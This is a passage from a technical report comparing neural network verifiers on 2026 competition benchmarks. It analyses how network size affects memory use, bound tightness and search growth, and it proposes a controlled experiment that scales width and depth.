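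Challenging Certified Training was the hardest of the image benchmarks with convolutional networks. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 instances, or 63.3%. The other tools settled only one more, with a counterexample that Vibecheck found in 4.2 seconds, and no tool settled the remaining 21. The four leading tools that entered finished in the same order as on CIFAR-100, but PyRAT's proofs fell from 69% of α,β-CROWN's total to 22%. This benchmark deliberately overrepresents slow instances, so its low percentages don't measure the effect of size either.

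The table shows α,β-CROWN's timeouts as a percentage of correctly classified images. It covers a standard and a wider CNN-7 for each of three combinations of dataset and radius, which is closer to a controlled comparison.

| Dataset and radius | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.9% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 5.7% | 9.6% |

The wider network had about twice as many timeouts in one case, 1.7 times as many in another and no more in the third. So width can make verification harder, but certified training for a large radius may prevent this. With only one network per cell, part of each difference could come from the random seed. The comparison also uses only one verifier, so it can't show whether the ranking of verifiers changes with width.

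### What gets worse as a network grows

Size affects a verifier through several mechanisms, and a tool that copes well with one may cope badly with another.

**Memory.** A zonotope verifier stores a matrix with one row per neuron in the current layer and one column per symbol. In CORA's 7×250 network for CIFAR-10, there are at most 3,072 + 1,750 columns, so the matrix takes up

$$250\times 4{,}822\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 4.8\ \text{MB}.$$

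A convolutional layer with 16 filters on a 32×32 image has 16,384 neurons. If half the neurons of one such layer are unstable, the matrix for the next layer of the same size takes up

$$16{,}384\times(3{,}072+8{,}192)\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 0.74\ \text{GB}.$$

A GPU with 24 GB could hold about 5,000 of the smaller matrices but only 32 of the larger ones, if it held nothing else. Storing only the nonzero entries can help in convolutional layers, and nnenum's developers improved their tool's handling of such layers in 2026 for this reason. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) instead divides a network's computations and stored weights among several GPUs, using two techniques from the training of large models.

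Bounds can become looser with depth because each layer can add to the error of the previous ones. Consider a linear layer in which each of 256 neurons adds up all 256 inputs with weights of 1/16 or −1/16. The signs can be chosen so that applying the layer twice returns the original values, so inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs in the same range. Interval bounds are calculated as if every input could take its worst value at once, so the range grows by a factor of 16 in each layer and reaches −256 to 256 after two.

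Linear bounds handle this case exactly because they keep track of the inputs. But they lose precision at every unstable ReLU, and later layers can amplify the error. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the loss usually grows with both depth and radius. The adversarially trained networks of Li and colleagues fit this pattern. On the smallest, CROWN proved 15% of images robust and PGD failed to break 22%, a gap of seven points. On the largest, the figures were 0% and 41%. Some of that gap may be due to the 60-second limit.

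Larger networks can have many more cases to check. If 5% of the neurons are unstable, a network with 1,750 neurons has about 88 to split, and one with 100,000 has 5,000. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, which limits how much faster software can help. BaVerLy, a verifier built by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, analyses similar images together. It was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying images one by one, and up to 4.1 times as fast. If every additional unstable neuron doubled the number of cases, a fourfold speed-up would offset only two more neurons. In practice, one split often makes many other neurons stable, so the number of cases usually grows more slowly.

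According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), a deep network can be hard to verify even if it is barely wider than its input, so restricting width cannot by itself make verification tractable. The effects of depth and width therefore need to be tested separately.

GPU tools lose part of their advantage when memory holds fewer cases at once. On small networks, a CPU tool may finish before parallel hardware makes a difference. SuperSimple was the only tool entered in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet that ran on the machine without a GPU. It proved no properties on either benchmark, but a single tool is weak evidence about CPU tools in general.

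König's results show a similar change between datasets. On ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, the CPU tools together proved 80% as many properties as the GPU tools on MNIST (1,744 vs. 2,180), but only 25% as many on CIFAR-10 (26 vs. 102). However, most of the CPU tools could not read 14 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks, so the hardware explains only part of the drop.

The fastest tool on easy instances may not settle the most instances overall. On one CIFAR-100 instance, PyRAT finished in 4.6 seconds, α,β-CROWN in 19 and NeuralSAT in 29. Yet over the whole benchmark, PyRAT settled 18 fewer instances than NeuralSAT and 41 fewer than α,β-CROWN. PyRAT seems to compute its initial bounds quickly, but its search is less effective when those bounds aren't enough to settle an instance. Its perfect result on ACAS Xu probably relied on splitting inputs instead of neurons.

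### What else differs between the benchmarks

ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100 differ in much more than size, and each of the other differences could change the order or the gaps.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark used a filter that removed every instance plain CROWN could prove, which has a large effect on the gaps between tools. ACAS Xu has no such filter. About 164 of the 200 remaining CIFAR-100 instances had no known counterexample. At the rate implied by the 2022 measurements for the smaller network, the filter would have removed around 420 easy instances. If all five leading tools could prove those 420, the difference between α,β-CROWN and PyRAT would still be 41 instances, but out of 620 instead of 200, so it would fall from 20.5 percentage points to about 6.6. Much of the wider spread on CIFAR-100 is therefore due to the selection of instances.

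The ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100 networks also differ in their training and in the input regions their properties cover. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which may favour CROWN-based verifiers. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of five inputs, while the CIFAR-100 properties allow a change of up to 1/255 in each of 3,072 inputs.

Developers also decide how much effort to put into each benchmark. α,β-CROWN's team had worked with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet since 2022, so it had plenty of time to find good settings. Vibecheck's results are evidence that tuning isn't the whole explanation. After only two months of development, it came within two instances of α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 and finished one instance ahead on TinyImageNet. But its developers could tune for these benchmarks too, so the results don't show how either tool would perform on an unfamiliar network.

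Some relevant tools are missing, most importantly BaDNB, which had the best results on König's CIFAR-10 networks. Hardware can also change from year to year. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT on the 64-processor CPU machine in 2025, but it used the GPU machine in 2026. Any change in its results on large networks between those years could come from the hardware as well as the software.

These explanations can be hard to separate, as with CORA's missing CIFAR-100 result. A zonotope tool could plausibly run out of memory or time on a network of this size. But CORA also reported none of the 33 counterexamples that SuperSimple found with a basic attack, often in about a second. Loose bounds can't explain that, so CORA's attack or software must have failed as well, though we can't tell which from the scores.

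### A test that varies only size

A direct test would scale one architecture. For example, a researcher could multiply the width of every hidden layer in a convolutional CIFAR-10 network by 1, 2, 4 and 8. Most of the weights connect hidden layers to each other, so the largest version would have nearly 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. A separate series would add layers while keeping the width fixed. GDVB can generate such variants, but the researcher would also have to control the training.

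Each size should have at least five networks, trained from different random seeds with the same method and hyperparameter search budget. The dataset, test images, time limit and hardware should stay the same across sizes. Every verifier should run with its default settings and again after an equal amount of automatic tuning. All the networks should classify the test images correctly, and the images should not be filtered using any one verifier's results. Several perturbation radii are necessary, because a single one may be too easy for the small networks or too hard for the large ones.

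The cost is manageable. Four widths with five seeds and 100 images each give 2,000 instances per radius. With six tools and a limit of five minutes, the total is at most

$$2{,}000\times 6\times 300\ \text{seconds}=1{,}000\ \text{hours},$$

or about 167 hours per tool. The 2026 competition budgeted 147.5 hours per tool. Three radii and two sets of settings would multiply the cost by six, though runs that finish early would reduce it.

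Even so, the trained networks would compute different functions, and a wide one might simply be more robust than a narrow one. A second series can avoid this by enlarging a network without changing what it computes. The researcher replaces a neuron with two identical copies and halves their outgoing weights. In the two-neuron example from the section on methods, this gives

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)+\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

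The best linear bound is still 1.125, so the copy doesn't loosen the initial bound, but it can make the search longer. Proving $f<1.05$ takes one split in the original network. In the enlarged network, if the first copy is active and the program keeps the old range for the second, the best bound is 1.0625, so the program has to split the second copy too. A verifier that detects the copies' shared input avoids the extra work. As with ReluSplitter, a good result might therefore reflect preprocessing, so this series should only supplement the trained networks.

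To find out why a tool falls behind, the researcher should record more than whether it settled each instance:

| Measurement | Mechanism it helps identify |
|---|---|
| Memory failures, with the full GPU memory and with half of it | Memory |
| Bound on the minimum margin before any split | Looseness of the bounds |
| Number of cases needed to finish | Growth of the search |
| Cases bounded per second | Use of the GPU |

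Suppose tool A falls behind tool B on networks eight times the original width. If both tools have the same initial bound and need the same number of cases, but A bounds far fewer cases per second, the cause is A's implementation or memory use. If A's initial bound is much worse, a larger GPU will probably not help.

The main result should be the difference between each pair of tools at each network size, with uncertainty calculated by resampling whole networks. If tool A leads tool B by 10 points on the smallest networks and by 2 on the largest, the order has held but A's advantage has mostly disappeared. A rank correlation can summarize many tools, but it would not show this change. Proofs and counterexamples also need separate comparisons, since a good attack may keep finding counterexamples at sizes where the bounds fail.

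### How far these networks are from deployed models

Even the larger benchmarks are small by current standards. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small among those in use, has about 1,800 times as many as the larger CIFAR-100 network and 50 times as many as VGG-16. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. They also replace the layer normalization standard in transformers with batch normalization, which becomes a fixed linear operation after training. Tools already differ widely on these simplified models.

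Training matters as well as scale, because the networks that verifiers handle best are trained to give up some accuracy for easier proofs. The wide CNN-7 for TinyImageNet classifies only 41.89% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 28.35% at a radius of 1/255. Most deployed classifiers have no such training, and the adversarially trained networks of Li and colleagues show that verifiers can prove much less without it.

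VGG-16 is the closest thing to a full-size image classifier in the 2026 benchmarks, but its 18 selected properties can't be used to calculate a certified accuracy for the network. In the leaderboard of Li and colleagues, which runs to August 2022, all the results on ImageNet (the large photograph collection VGG-16 was built for) under max-norm perturbations came from randomized smoothing, not deterministic proofs. NeuralSAT's developers have started working on bounds for GPT-style language models, but none of the 2026 benchmarks includes one, so the competition doesn't rank verifiers on such models.
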